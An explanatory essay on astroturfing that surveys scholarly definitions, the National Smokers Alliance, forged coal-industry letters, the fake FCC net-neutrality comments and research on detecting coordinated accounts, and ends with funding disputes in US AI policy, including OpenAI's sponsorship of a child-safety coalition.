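# Astroturfing: the Concept, the Research, and the Accusations in AI Policy

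## The term, its definitions, and the tobacco and fossil-fuel cases

Astroturfing is the practice of presenting sponsored or centrally organised political support as the spontaneous and independent view of citizens. The word plays on "grassroots", an American term for politics that starts among ordinary people, and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass named after the Houston Astrodome. Writers on the subject most often quote a 1985 remark by Lloyd Bentsen, a Democratic senator from Texas. The insurance industry was fighting proposals to tax employee fringe benefits and the growing value of life insurance policies, and had spent more than $5 million on a campaign that produced 1.6 million pieces of mail to lawmakers. "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astro Turf," Bentsen said of the mail he had received, as The Washington Post reported on 7 August. "This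 is generated mail."

The metaphor predates Bentsen, although Lyon and Maxwell's *Astroturf* (2004) says he coined it, and The Christian Science Monitor's *The time-honored practice of Astroturf lobbying* says he probably did. Word Histories' etymology page *‘Astroturf’* traces it to an essay of 3 June 1972 in which the political writer Sam Smith mocked that year's Democratic presidential candidates for their sudden conversion to populism, calling the new populism "just a bunch of salesmen hawking Astroturf". A small Nebraska newspaper applied the comparison to local government in 1976. In 1980 the columnist Richard Reeves applied it to Roger Staubach, a famous football quarterback who was campaigning for Ronald Reagan and had called himself "a grass roots guy".

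Bentsen seems to have extended the term to lobbying mail, and he went on using it. In 1986 a liquor trade association ran newspaper advertisements with coupons that readers could clip and send to Congress to protest a tax increase. Bentsen's office received 190 of them, and by his account, which Popik reprints in *Astroturf (Astroturfing)*, readers had altered a third of them to support the tax. The campaign was artificial, but some of the people it reached had opinions of their own, a complication that also recurs in the scholarly literature.

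### What scholars mean by it

The economists Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell give the narrowest definition of astroturf. They define it as a firm's covert subsidy to a group that already holds similar views, so that the group lobbies when it normally would not. One of their examples is People for the West!, which described itself as a grassroots campaign for western communities. In 1992 it got 96% of its funding from corporate sponsors. These included mining companies, which had an interest in keeping an 1872 law that let them acquire public land at $5 an acre.

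Their formal model shows why the secrecy matters. An official must choose how strict a rule, *p*, to impose on a new factory, and wants it to match the harm the factory will do, *θ*. The official's loss is (*p* − *θ*)². An interest group knows the true harm but has a bias, *δ*, so its loss is (*p* − *θ* − *δ*)², plus the cost of lobbying, *l*, if it lobbies. Suppose that the harm is either 0 (low) or 1 (high), and that a group friendly to the factory wants every rule one unit laxer than the official does (*δ* = −1). If the official sets the lax rule when the group lobbies and the strict rule when it doesn't, lobbying is worth 3 units to the group when the harm is low and only 1 unit when it is high. With a lobbying cost between 1 and 3, the group lobbies only when the harm is low, so the official can rely on its message. If the firm secretly pays enough to bring the group's cost below 1,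 the group lobbies in either case and its lobbying carries no information. An official who knew of the subsidy would discount the message, but one who didn't could be misled even if all the group's supporters were real.

Edward Walker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, draws the boundary differently. His book *Grassroots for Hire* studies the consultants who organise public campaigns for paying clients. In an interview with Henry Farrell, he said that any one of three features makes a campaign astroturf. The organisers may give people heavy incentives to take part, sometimes including money. They may claim mass support without disclosing that the campaign has only one or a few sponsors. Or, "most egregiously", they may use forgery, fraud or misrepresentation.

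Two more recent definitions come from research on the internet. Kovic, Rauchfleisch and colleagues (2018), in *Digital astroturfing in politics*, define digital astroturfing as online activity that is initiated by political actors and is manufactured, deceptive and strategic. They hold that online activity either is astroturfing or is not, while offline astroturfing can include varying degrees of real grassroots activity. That distinction is probably too sharp, since they also accept that unpaid sympathisers can take part online. Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2019), who studied a campaign by South Korea's intelligence service in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, define astroturfing as a centrally coordinated campaign whose participants pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently. The messages may be entirely true and genuine believers may join in, because the deception concerns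 who is speaking and on whose instructions.

*‘To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts’* (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2013), a study of tobacco industry documents, gives the broadest of the five definitions. It covers any seemingly grassroots movement that a corporation, trade association, political interest group or public relations firm has funded, created or conceived.

| Definition | Must the sponsor be hidden? | Must the supporters be fake? | Must the sponsor be a company? |
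|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon and Maxwell | Yes | No, they share the firm's views | Yes |
| Walker, to Farrell | No, but hiding it is enough | No, but forgery is enough | No |
| Kovic and colleagues (online only) | Yes, the activity must deceive | The show of independent opinion must be | No, it can even be a single citizen |
| Keller and colleagues | The central direction must be | They pose as independent, though believers may join | No |
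| Fallin and colleagues | Not stated | No | No |

Whether a movement counts as astroturfing can depend on the definition used, even when the facts are agreed. The Tea Party, the American movement against taxes and big government that rose to prominence in 2009, received training, materials and organisers from national groups with corporate money. Fallin and colleagues conclude that it was not purely grassroots and that it grew partly out of decades of work by the tobacco industry and other corporate interests. Kovic and colleagues, who could accept the same facts, use the movement to illustrate a "grassroots orchestra", an earlier scholar's term for a genuine movement that political actors come to steer.

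### Three tests, and why payment is not among them

Asking three separate questions makes the concept clearer. The first is whether the campaign has a hidden sponsor, meaning that the people it tries to persuade or recruit do not know who pays for it or directs it. The second is whether it disguises coordination by presenting messages that were planned together as independent opinions. The third is whether its support is false, because the claimed supporters do not exist, never consented, joined under a misleading account of the cause, or care far less than the campaign claims. None of the scholars above divides the concept in quite this way, but each question has a source in their work. Lyon and Maxwell's definition rests on the hidden sponsor, Keller and colleagues' on disguised coordination, and the forgery in Walker's list is a form of false support.

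A campaign can meet one test and not the others. Lyon and Maxwell quote the head of a public relations firm, Davies Communications, on how his telephone callers produced letters to politicians. The callers asked people whether they would write a letter. If someone agreed but had no time, a writer at the firm composed it over the phone, and staff copied it out by hand, on "little kitty cat stationery" if the sender was an elderly woman. They varied the stamps and envelopes so that the letters would look like the work of many unconnected people. This is a clear case of disguised coordination, but every sender existed and had agreed to a letter. It is harder to know how much the senders cared, and the description leaves open whether the callers named their client.

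Payment is too common to serve as a test of its own. Walker told Farrell that the picture of grassroots politics as unprompted and spontaneous "has always been something of a myth", since effective campaigns of every kind need organisations, and organisations need money and staff. Consultants who sell mobilisation mostly copy citizen groups by finding likely supporters, studying the opposition and looking for allies. Their client lists include nearly 40% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and government agencies make up about 7% of their clients. Walker advises these consultants to find people who have their own interest in the cause and to be open about the client. A campaign run that way has a paid organiser and real supporters, and it meets none of the three tests for astroturfing. Paying the supporters is different because the money may be their reason for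 turning up.

Walker thinks open mobilisation can also do harm. Consultants need many participants, so they approach people who are already politically active and strongly partisan, which amplifies groups that politicians already hear from. They also recruit minority organisations as tokens of broad support. He cites a campaign by Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, which enlisted local chapters of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, against a reform proposal from the US tax agency. These objections concern unequal influence, though, and can apply to a campaign that deceives no one.

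In *The industry behind TurboTax's astroturfing*, Walker (2014) makes the more optimistic claim that the most deceptive campaigns often backfire because journalists and advocacy groups find them out. But campaigns that nobody exposes can't be counted. Kovic and colleagues chose not to base their typology on exposed cases alone for much the same reason, since those cases may not represent the rest.

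### The National Smokers Alliance

By the late 1980s, local campaigners were winning smoke-free laws across the United States, and the cigarette companies had too little public credibility to oppose them convincingly in their own names. R. J. Reynolds built a network of "smokers' rights" groups, whose field coordinators gave members meeting agendas, letters to editors and officials, and a script for telephoning politicians. Philip Morris created the National Smokers Alliance in 1993.

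A peer-reviewed study by Fallin and colleagues traced the alliance to Philip Morris, using an online archive of more than 80 million pages of previously secret tobacco industry documents. They found a draft Philip Morris plan for the alliance, dated July 1993, in which the company complained that lobbying was becoming harder and that even politicians from tobacco states were becoming discouraged. They also found a political plan for the alliance written that year by Burson-Marsteller, Philip Morris's public relations firm. Philip Morris conceived the idea and supplied almost all the money, and the planners presented the alliance as independent of the industry. Its president, Thomas Humber, had handled the Philip Morris account as a senior vice president at Burson-Marsteller, and its vice president, Gary Auxier, had worked on the same account. For the funding, Fallin and colleagues cite the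 July plan, an October 1994 document from the files of Brown & Williamson, a rival cigarette maker, and a 1995 book by John Stauber and Sheldon Rampton, two critics of the public relations industry. Fallin and colleagues are tobacco-control researchers writing for tobacco-control advocates, but the July plan is Philip Morris's own document.

The best description of the recruiting also comes from a critic, Stauber, who published it in the newsletter PR Watch in 1994. SourceWatch's *National Smokers Alliance* reprints it. Burson-Marsteller bought full-page newspaper advertisements with free telephone numbers. Every caller received the alliance's newsletter for three months, ten membership cards to pass on, and stickers for shops and restaurants on which smokers could write how much they had spent there. Paid recruiters, mostly unemployed college students, signed people up in bars and bowling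 alleys. The head of the membership drive said that 180 recruiters in Chicago enrolled more than 40,000 members in two months. A member who brought in ten others at $10 each could win a T-shirt. In one mailing, the alliance urged hundreds of thousands of smokers to write to the federal workplace-safety agency to oppose a proposed smoking rule. Stauber reported that the alliance's materials did not name its corporate funders and organisers.

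The figure of 300,000 members comes from the alliance itself, as do the Chicago numbers. Nothing in the published documents suggests that staff invented members, and smokers had their own interest in where they could smoke. But joining took little effort, perhaps a conversation in a bar, and the organisers had plans for members that the recruiting material barely mentioned. SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion* describes an internal list of Burson-Marsteller's ideas for using the alliance. They included an advertising campaign to draw customers away from Taco Bell, a restaurant chain that had gone smoke-free by choice, and getting members to help pay for Philip Morris's lawsuits. The list is not evidence that anyone carried out these suggestions.

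Of the three tests, only the hidden sponsor is proven. Disguised coordination is likely but less complete. The alliance prompted its members to write to regulators, who would have taken the letters as the views of individual smokers, but it also campaigned openly as an organisation. False support is unproven. The members were real, but they may not have been very committed. One sign of this is that the alliance sought money from another cigarette company after Philip Morris withdrew its support. Humber wrote to Lorillard to ask for funds in July 1999, and the alliance's national operations ended that year. According to *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a history of the alliance, its efforts to weaken tobacco regulation and taxes succeeded in only some campaigns.

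The tobacco industry's role in the alliance was never completely secret. In May 1994 the National Journal, a Washington magazine, observed that the alliance was starting to look like a subsidiary of Burson-Marsteller. A draft text from about the same time, apparently in Philip Morris's voice, acknowledges working with four other tobacco-related companies "to facilitate the development" of the alliance, but insists that it belonged to the smokers. Reporters could point to shared staff and suspicious funding within a year or so, but the evidence of who had conceived the alliance, and why, was in Philip Morris's files, which Fallin and colleagues searched in 2011 and 2012.

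### Forged letters and oil-industry rallies

In the summer of 2009 the House of Representatives was considering the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions. Tom Perriello, a Democrat from Virginia, received letters against the bill on the stationery of local organisations, including the Charlottesville branch of the NAACP and Creciendo Juntas, another minority group. The organisations had not written the letters, which came from Bonner & Associates, a Washington firm that specialised in grassroots lobbying. SourceWatch's *Astroturf*, a page from a watchdog group hostile to corporate lobbying, recounts the events and cites newspapers of the time. House investigators eventually identified 14 forged letters to Perriello and two other Democrats, Kathy Dahlkemper and Chris Carney. Dahlkemper and Carney voted against the bill, though nobody has shown that the letters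 influenced their votes.

Bonner apologised and said that the firm had sent the letters by "mistake". The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, a coal industry group, had hired the Hawthorn Group, which had in turn hired Bonner. The coalition said that it had not known of the forgeries beforehand and did not condone them. In October, its president told a House committee that the coalition had never opposed the bill, but a press release from June had said that it "cannot support this bill, as it is written".

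These letters meet all three tests. They concealed the coal industry's part in them, one firm produced what looked like the separate views of several organisations, and the supposed authors had not consented. It is still unclear how far up the chain people knew about the forgery. Not all of Bonner's work was forgery, however. The firm's ordinary business was to find real people and persuade them, one at a time, to back a client's position. The journalist William Greider described this work in 1992, with 300 telephone lines and young callers looking for respectable "white hat" citizens. A 1986 proposal to defeat a ban on tobacco advertising, which DeSmog's *Bonner & Associates* quotes from the tobacco files, offers the same service, with paid state coordinators, a database of supporters, newspaper editorials and a "phone-in day". Forging a letter takes less work but is much easier to expose,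 because the supposed author can deny it. The Charlottesville groups did so within weeks, while journalists were still finding new material in the 1986 proposal 23 years later.

The second fossil-fuel case from that summer is less clear. The American Petroleum Institute, the trade association of the US oil and gas industry, organised rallies against the climate legislation under the name Energy Citizens. DeSmog, a site that campaigns against what it calls the climate denial industry, accused energy companies of busing their own employees to the rallies at lunchtime, and the institute of passing the events off as spontaneous public enthusiasm. If that is accurate, the rallies meet the test of disguised coordination. It would not show that the sponsor was hidden, because an industry can organise a rally openly, and the accusation does not establish what the organisers told the press or the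 people attending. It also would not show that the support was false, since an oil worker may sincerely fear for his job. Whether the companies paid employees for the time or pressed them to attend matters a great deal, but DeSmog offers no documents or attendance figures on this. On this evidence, Energy Citizens was an organised show of support by people with a stake in the outcome, which is a weaker charge than the one against Bonner.

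Outsiders had to rely on leaks, lawsuits and congressional inquiries in such cases partly because American law required so little disclosure. Lyon and Maxwell recount that Senator Carl Levin proposed making companies report what they spent on astroturf lobbying, but Congress removed his proposal from the bill before passing it. In 2009 The Christian Science Monitor reported that efforts to stir up the public still generally went undisclosed. It cited an estimate by the political scientist James Thurber that lobbying of all kinds in Washington cost around $9 billion, compared with the $3.24 billion that clients had spent on registered lobbyists in 2008.

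## What studies of messages and experiments can show

Leaked files and lawsuits can reveal who planned a campaign, but they often surface years later, if at all. Messages are usually public from the start, so researchers have tried to recognise astroturfing from them alone. Their methods apply mainly to disguised coordination. Researchers can find accounts whose posting matches more often than chance would explain, but they can rarely identify a sponsor, and they can't tell whether the people behind the accounts believe what they post.

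### How researchers detect coordination

Truthy was an early system for tracking political messages on Twitter. In *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010), its builders, Ratkiewicz, Conover and colleagues, illustrated the problem with a case that two other researchers had documented. During a special election in Massachusetts, nine fake accounts posted 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared one of the candidates. The tweets mentioned users who had already shown an interest in the election, and many of them passed the link on. Within hours the website was at the top of Google's results for "martha coakley", the name of a candidate. Because the users who spread the link may well have been sincere, Ratkiewicz and colleagues studied how a message spread instead of judging its content or each account separately.

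For each hashtag, link or phrase, Truthy mapped which accounts had retweeted or mentioned which others. The researchers trained software on the shape of these maps, the emotional tone of the tweets and visitors' reports of suspicious messages. In preliminary tests, about 90% of the software's answers matched human judgements, but the people judging had no independent proof of who ran the accounts.

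Newer methods link accounts that do the same thing at about the same time, even if they never interact. *Who's in the Gang?* (Weber and Neumann, 2020) describes one such method. The researcher first chooses a trace, such as identical text, the same link or a retweet of the same post, and then a time window. The window matters because two people who share an article on the same day have probably just read the same news, while two who repeatedly share the same things within minutes of each other may be following instructions. The software links each pair of accounts that match within a window and weights the link by the number of matches. An algorithm then searches the network for groups with unusually heavy links. Finally, the researcher compares these groups with ordinary users, since any large crowd discussing the same event will produce some matches by chance.

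Which accounts a study identifies as coordinated depends heavily on the researcher's choices at each step. Weber and Neumann applied their method to 115,913 tweets from 20,563 accounts around a regional election in Australia in 2018, looking for accounts that retweeted the same posts within a set time. With a 15-minute window they found 633 accounts in coordinated groups. With a one-day window they found 815, but only 100 accounts were on both lists. They then kept the 15-minute window and tried two other grouping algorithms. One produced a single group of 1,041 accounts, including 56 of the original 633. The other found 85 accounts, including 36 of the original 633. A count of "coordinated accounts" therefore means little unless the researcher reports the settings and has tested them against independent proof of which accounts belonged to a campaign.

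### Tests against real campaigns

Keller and colleagues studied a campaign in which South Korea's intelligence service tried to influence the 2012 national elections through Twitter accounts that posed as ordinary citizens. The researchers had unusually reliable evidence of which accounts took part, because the account names came from the agents' laptops and appeared in court documents. They examined three things the campaign accounts did: they retweeted one another, posted the same text at almost the same moment ("co-tweeting"), and retweeted the same third-party post at almost the same moment ("co-retweeting"). Automated accounts were only a small part of the operation, so a search for bots would have missed most of it.

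In *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, the same team (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) asked whether these patterns appear elsewhere and gave a reason to expect that they do. Campaign organisers pay people who may not care about the cause, and can't supervise them closely. Hired posters can meet a quota most easily by pasting the same text into several accounts. Volunteers take their cues from one another, so their messages should spread more gradually and vary more in wording.

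The researchers gathered 46 campaigns (the South Korean one and all those Twitter had published by February 2021) and analysed the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts if both had posted the same text within one minute, or had retweeted the same posts within one minute of each other at least ten times, and they counted any account with a link as detected. On average the method caught 74% of the accounts in a campaign. For the American operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran false accounts around the 2016 presidential election, it caught more than 80% and wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary users.

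Those ordinary users were a fairly demanding comparison. For six of the cases, Schoch and colleagues drew one sample of users from the target country who tweeted about as much as the campaign accounts, and another of users who had posted under the same hashtags in the same period. The campaign accounts still stood out, and they posted mostly in office hours and less on local days off. The researchers also examined #allesindenArm, a German campaign in which influencers and other users encouraged COVID-19 vaccination. They judged it genuine, and its participants coordinated about as little as the random users. But this is only one grassroots campaign, and others may be more tightly organised.

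The study may also be partly circular. Twitter did not reveal how it had identified most of the campaigns, and if it had looked for simultaneous posting, the researchers would find simultaneous posting. They raise this objection and offer some evidence against it. Twitter released the accounts from one Iranian campaign in batches several months apart, although accounts in different batches had been posting the same text together, which suggests that it was not searching for that pattern. The objection does not apply to the South Korean accounts, whose names did not come from Twitter. But the data do not include campaigns that nobody has caught, and those may coordinate more carefully.

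### Why many flags can be wrong

A detector that makes few mistakes in a test can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags in use. Suppose 10,000 accounts are discussing a bill and 1% of them belong to a campaign's hired staff. A detector catches 80% of the hired accounts and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It flags 80 of the 100 hired accounts and 297 of the 9,900 others, so only 80 of its 377 flags, about one in five, are right.

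| Hired accounts among the 10,000 | Ordinary accounts wrongly flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 80 | 297 | 21% |
| 1% | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 50% | 3% | 4,000 | 150 | 96% |

Even with an error rate of 1%, like the one Schoch and colleagues report for the American case, most flags would be wrong if hired accounts were this rare. Their comparison sample was as large as the campaign, which is sensible for measuring error rates but makes the share of hired accounts closer to the last row of the table than to an ordinary political debate. The example also favours detection by assuming that mistakes are spread evenly. In practice they would probably fall on the most organised citizens, such as members of a campaign group who all receive the same email on the same morning.

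Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, ran a test closer to these conditions. They compared ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed mostly to governments with four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic security researchers and random users. Their software classified a whole community's activity over a day or a week, using six kinds of trace. On new activity from campaigns it had already learned from, its F1 score was 0.98. (F1 combines the share of campaign activity caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) On unfamiliar campaigns and communities, its best score was 0.71, when it caught 88% of campaign activity and 60% of its flags were correct. When legitimate activity outnumbered campaign activity by nine to one, only 28% of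 its flags on weekly data were correct.

Some of the mistakes were easy to explain. The software classified members of Congress as a disinformation campaign when they reacted to the 2019 State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency later that month. It did the same to the UK Parliament around Remembrance Sunday. Vargas and colleagues concluded that coordination is a spectrum, and that forcing a yes-or-no answer would lead platforms to suspend legitimate accounts.

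Schoch and colleagues object that politicians are a poor comparison group because staff often run their accounts, so the accounts don't behave like those of the citizens astroturfers imitate. This objection is fair if the aim is to separate paid trolls from private individuals. But advocacy organisations also have staff, shared drafts and planned days of action, so members of Congress may be a better comparison for them than random users.

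*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey that now covers 125 papers, reports that researchers have no shared definition of coordination and no agreed model of how much matching activity would occur without it. The survey also separates authenticity from harm. Some protesters in the Arab Spring hid their identities to escape reprisals, which was inauthentic but mostly harmless, while hate groups can coordinate openly under their members' own names. Analysts usually have to infer intent from visible actions.

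Social media companies disagree for similar reasons, and their decisions on whether to remove accounts depend partly on their own policies. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok organised mass bookings for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stayed away, leaving many seats empty. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them because they had used no fake accounts. Google and Twitter reported takedowns over Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's democracy movement, while Reddit decided that the activity did not break its rules.

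### The net-neutrality comments

The largest documented case of false support in American rule-making shows how much private records can add to the evidence from messages. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, invited comments on its plan to repeal the net-neutrality rules. Those rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. In 2021 the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel 2021, *New York Attorney General*, Associated Press).

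The fake comments supported both sides. More than 8.5 million favoured repeal and came from a campaign on which Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, had spent $4.2 million. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rules. About 1.6 million more also favoured the rules, many with addresses outside the United States, and investigators could not establish their source. Slightly more than half of the fake comments therefore opposed the industry's position, although the industry's batch was the largest and the only one with a known corporate sponsor.

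The industry's contractors mainly faked consent. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake* reports that, in one part of the campaign, Broadband for America's political consultancy passed the work to a second company, which brought in a small advertising firm in California. The firm claimed that its online advertisements had persuaded more than 1.5 million people to let it comment in their names. None of them had agreed. The firm had copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from records that hackers had stolen and someone had posted online in 2016, and reused most of the rest from an earlier FCC proceeding.

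The industry's batch meets all three tests for astroturfing, since the organisers also hid the industry's involvement and presented the comments as the views of separate citizens. How much the client knew is a separate question, as it was with the forged coal letters of 2009. Arbel reports that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", and so concluded that they had not broken New York law, though the organisers had ignored warning signs. Three other contractors, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million and change their practices.

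The comments alone could not have settled most of this. BuzzFeed News had already traced much of the fraud in a 2019 investigation, but the names and text in a public comment don't show what a contractor promised its client or whether the contractor has any record of consent. The FCC had refused to cooperate with the state's inquiry, MediaPost's *New York AG Casts Wide Net In Probe Of Fake Net Neutrality* reported. In 2018 James's predecessor, Barbara Underwood, subpoenaed 14 organisations. According to BuzzFeed News' *14 Groups Have Been Subpoenaed Over The Millions Of Anti-Net Neutrality Comments*, they included Broadband for America and, on the other side, the campaign groups Free Press, Demand Progress and Fight for the Future. A subpoena is a demand for records and does not imply guilt. The internal documents that the investigators eventually obtained showed that the industry campaign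 was meant to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

Fake comments appeared on both sides, but the comments that seem genuine almost all opposed repeal. *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018) used about 800,000 comments that the data scientist Jeff Kao had separated from form letters and fraud campaigns by their distinctive wording. Of these, 99.7% opposed repeal. That figure comes from a manual review of 1,000 comments, of which all but three were opposed (Education Week, 2018). If those 1,000 were a random sample, the true share would very probably lie between 99% and 100%.

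Singel's summary is sympathetic to the rules, but the result is so lopsided that bias could have had little effect on how he interpreted it. People who write their own comment to a regulator care far more than most, however, so the figure doesn't measure public opinion as a poll would. The filter also removed form letters signed by real people, and, as Vice noted at the time, not all comments sent through online campaigns were fake.

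### When software writes the messages

Kao's filter relied on the effort that writing takes. In 2017 it was reasonable to assume that hundreds of thousands of differently worded comments came from about as many people. Someone using a language model can now produce that many variations on a single argument with little effort. When the New York findings came out, Schneier on Security (2021) argued that investigators had caught the fake comments because they were relatively crude, and warned that AI could generate convincing ones in large numbers.

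Co-tweeting has the same weakness. Schoch and colleagues expected hired posters to repeat themselves because original writing takes effort, but a language model removes most of that effort. If each account words the message differently, a search for identical text will find nothing, even if one person runs all the accounts. This follows from how the method works, but how much detection actually declines will depend on what else the accounts do together.

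Coordinated accounts may retweet the same posts, share the same links or become active at the same times. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using several such traces on two Twitter datasets, one with ground truth. Looking at a single kind of action missed important patterns, and it was hard to know beforehand which kind would reveal the most. Merging all the actions into one network lost much of the structure. Keeping a separate layer for each action and analysing the layers together worked best, preserving nearly all the groups that the single-action methods had found and uncovering others. However, requiring accounts to match on every kind of action will catch only the most tightly coordinated ones.

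Searching for shared actions instead of matching text can wrongly flag genuine supporters, though. They seldom write the same sentence in the same minute, but they retweet one another constantly. In Schoch and colleagues' tests, plain retweeting produced more false alarms than either of the other patterns. As wording becomes less informative, investigators will probably depend more on evidence that outsiders can't see, such as the internet addresses behind accounts, contractors' payments and records of consent.

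### Whether astroturfing works, and whom it harms

None of this shows that astroturfing changes anyone's mind, and few researchers have tested that directly. One early experiment, by Charles Cho and colleagues in 2011, involved more than 200 undergraduates. According to DeSmog's *The Science of Astroturfing* (2011), the researchers built imitation astroturf and grassroots websites about global warming. Students who used the astroturf sites were less certain afterwards about the causes of global warming than those who used the grassroots sites.

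The result suggests that such websites can create doubt, but it is weaker evidence that the disguise helps. Real front groups and environmental groups argue for different conclusions, and if the imitations did too, the arguments alone could explain the difference. A cleaner test would show everyone the same text and vary only the named sponsor. Students' reactions to a website are also limited evidence of whether voters or officials would change a policy.

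Exposing astroturfing can damage trust in the organisation responsible, and perhaps in groups that have done nothing wrong. Lock and Seele gave people short descriptions of lobbying practices and found that they regarded an astroturfing organisation as barely trustworthy or authentic, and even less so if they thought the practice was common. People normally trust advocacy organisations to speak for the members they claim to represent, and Walker and Le (2022), in *Poisoning the Well*, conclude that astroturfing harms trust in such organisations. Political opponents also have a reason to accuse a group of astroturfing whether or not they can prove it, since people who believe a false charge will presumably lose trust in the group just as they would if it were true.

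## Funding records in the AI policy fight

The two main camps in American AI policy accuse each other of manufacturing public support, and both rely heavily on funding records as evidence. One camp has mostly opposed state laws on AI and wants a single federal standard. Its largest organisation is Leading the Future, a super PAC. In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave it $12.5 million each, according to federal records cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Really Doesn’t Like the Attention Its Co-Founder’s Political Donations Are Getting*. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, have each given it $25 million, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The other camp wants stronger rules. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First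 Action, a nonprofit that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Campaign groups such as Encode, a small organisation that worked on California's AI safety law, depend more on philanthropists.

### What the groups must disclose

A super PAC may spend without limit on elections if it stays independent of the candidates, and it must name its donors in reports to the Federal Election Commission. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, may also campaign, though politics can't be its main activity. It publishes a tax return with its total income and spending, but it generally doesn't have to tell the public who its donors are. A group that spends money on the November 2026 elections may not have to file that return until November 2027.

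Political organisers often pair a 501(c)(4) nonprofit with a super PAC. If a company gives $1 million to the nonprofit, which passes it to the super PAC, the super PAC will normally report the nonprofit as its donor. A voter who looks up the record won't learn that the money came from the company.

California has a stricter rule for committees that an outside organisation sponsors. The committee's official name must include the sponsor's name, according to Public.Law's *CA Gov't Code Section 84102*. The *Sponsored committee fact sheet* from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) gives this example: "Citizens in Support of Measure A, Sponsored by the Pasadena Firefighters, Local 1210". The commission also lists the ten largest contributors to any ballot committee that has raised more than $1 million, according to the FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, and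 links to a database of contributions of $100 or more.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In late 2025 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, were promoting rival California ballot measures on chatbots and children. On 9 January 2026 they announced a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required AI companies to distinguish children from adults, submit to independent safety audits and give parents more control. Common Sense Media (2026) welcomed OpenAI's "full support" in the announcement, so the company's backing was public from the start. OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*.

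The day before the announcement, three OpenAI lawyers formed a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. On 22 January Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for the company, signed OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing in which the committee's full name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The filing also contains a figure of $61 billion, which appears to be a parent company's capital in the OpenAI subsidiary that filed the form, not a gift to the coalition.

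The people the coalition tried to recruit learned much less, the San Francisco Standard reported on 1 April. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026), a hostile post on a VPN company's blog, has the fullest summary of the Standard's findings. In February, emails to child safety groups described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer, where the law required it.

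OpenAI then dropped its plan for a ballot measure and turned to the state legislature. Fairplay, another children's advocacy group, welcomed the decision in a joint statement with Encode on 12 February (Fairplay, 2026). In March the coalition's public relations firms sent groups new emails asking them to endorse general principles for child safety, without mentioning OpenAI even in small print.

The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations. Neither its home page nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. Two members left after they learned of the company's role, and a third told the Standard that it had first heard of the connection from the newspaper. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, declined to join once he discovered who was behind the coalition.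 One nonprofit leader, whom the Standard did not name, called the emails "pretty misleading" but did not accuse the senders of lying.

OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo. The News International's *OpenAI caught funding child AI group without disclosure* quotes a reply from OpenAI and coalition members: "We are fighting for the strongest child AI safety law in the nation." The reply defends the policy but does not address the complaint about the sponsor.

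All these accounts of the emails rely on the Standard's reporting, so they count as one source. The state filing is separate evidence, and it leaves no doubt about who the sponsor was. OpenAI had disclosed its role to the state, but a nonprofit director who received the March email would have had to look up the committee to find it. The sponsor was therefore hidden from the people whose endorsement the coalition wanted, and the naming rule was more useful to reporters and opponents than to them.

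OpenAI's role in the ballot measure was public. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* named the company as co-sponsor early in 2026, when two technology policy groups warned that the measure would protect AI companies from liability. But a group could know that OpenAI supported the measure without knowing that the company was paying for a coalition with a different name and a more general list of principles. Some of the company's critics also had reasons to oppose the measure that were unrelated to the emails. In March, EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure, partly because it would limit families' ability to sue.

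The evidence of false support is more limited. Three of the 14 members say they did not know about OpenAI's involvement, and nothing suggests the other 11 were misled or had changed their minds. The emails also listed state legislators' offices as collaborators, but those legislators told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

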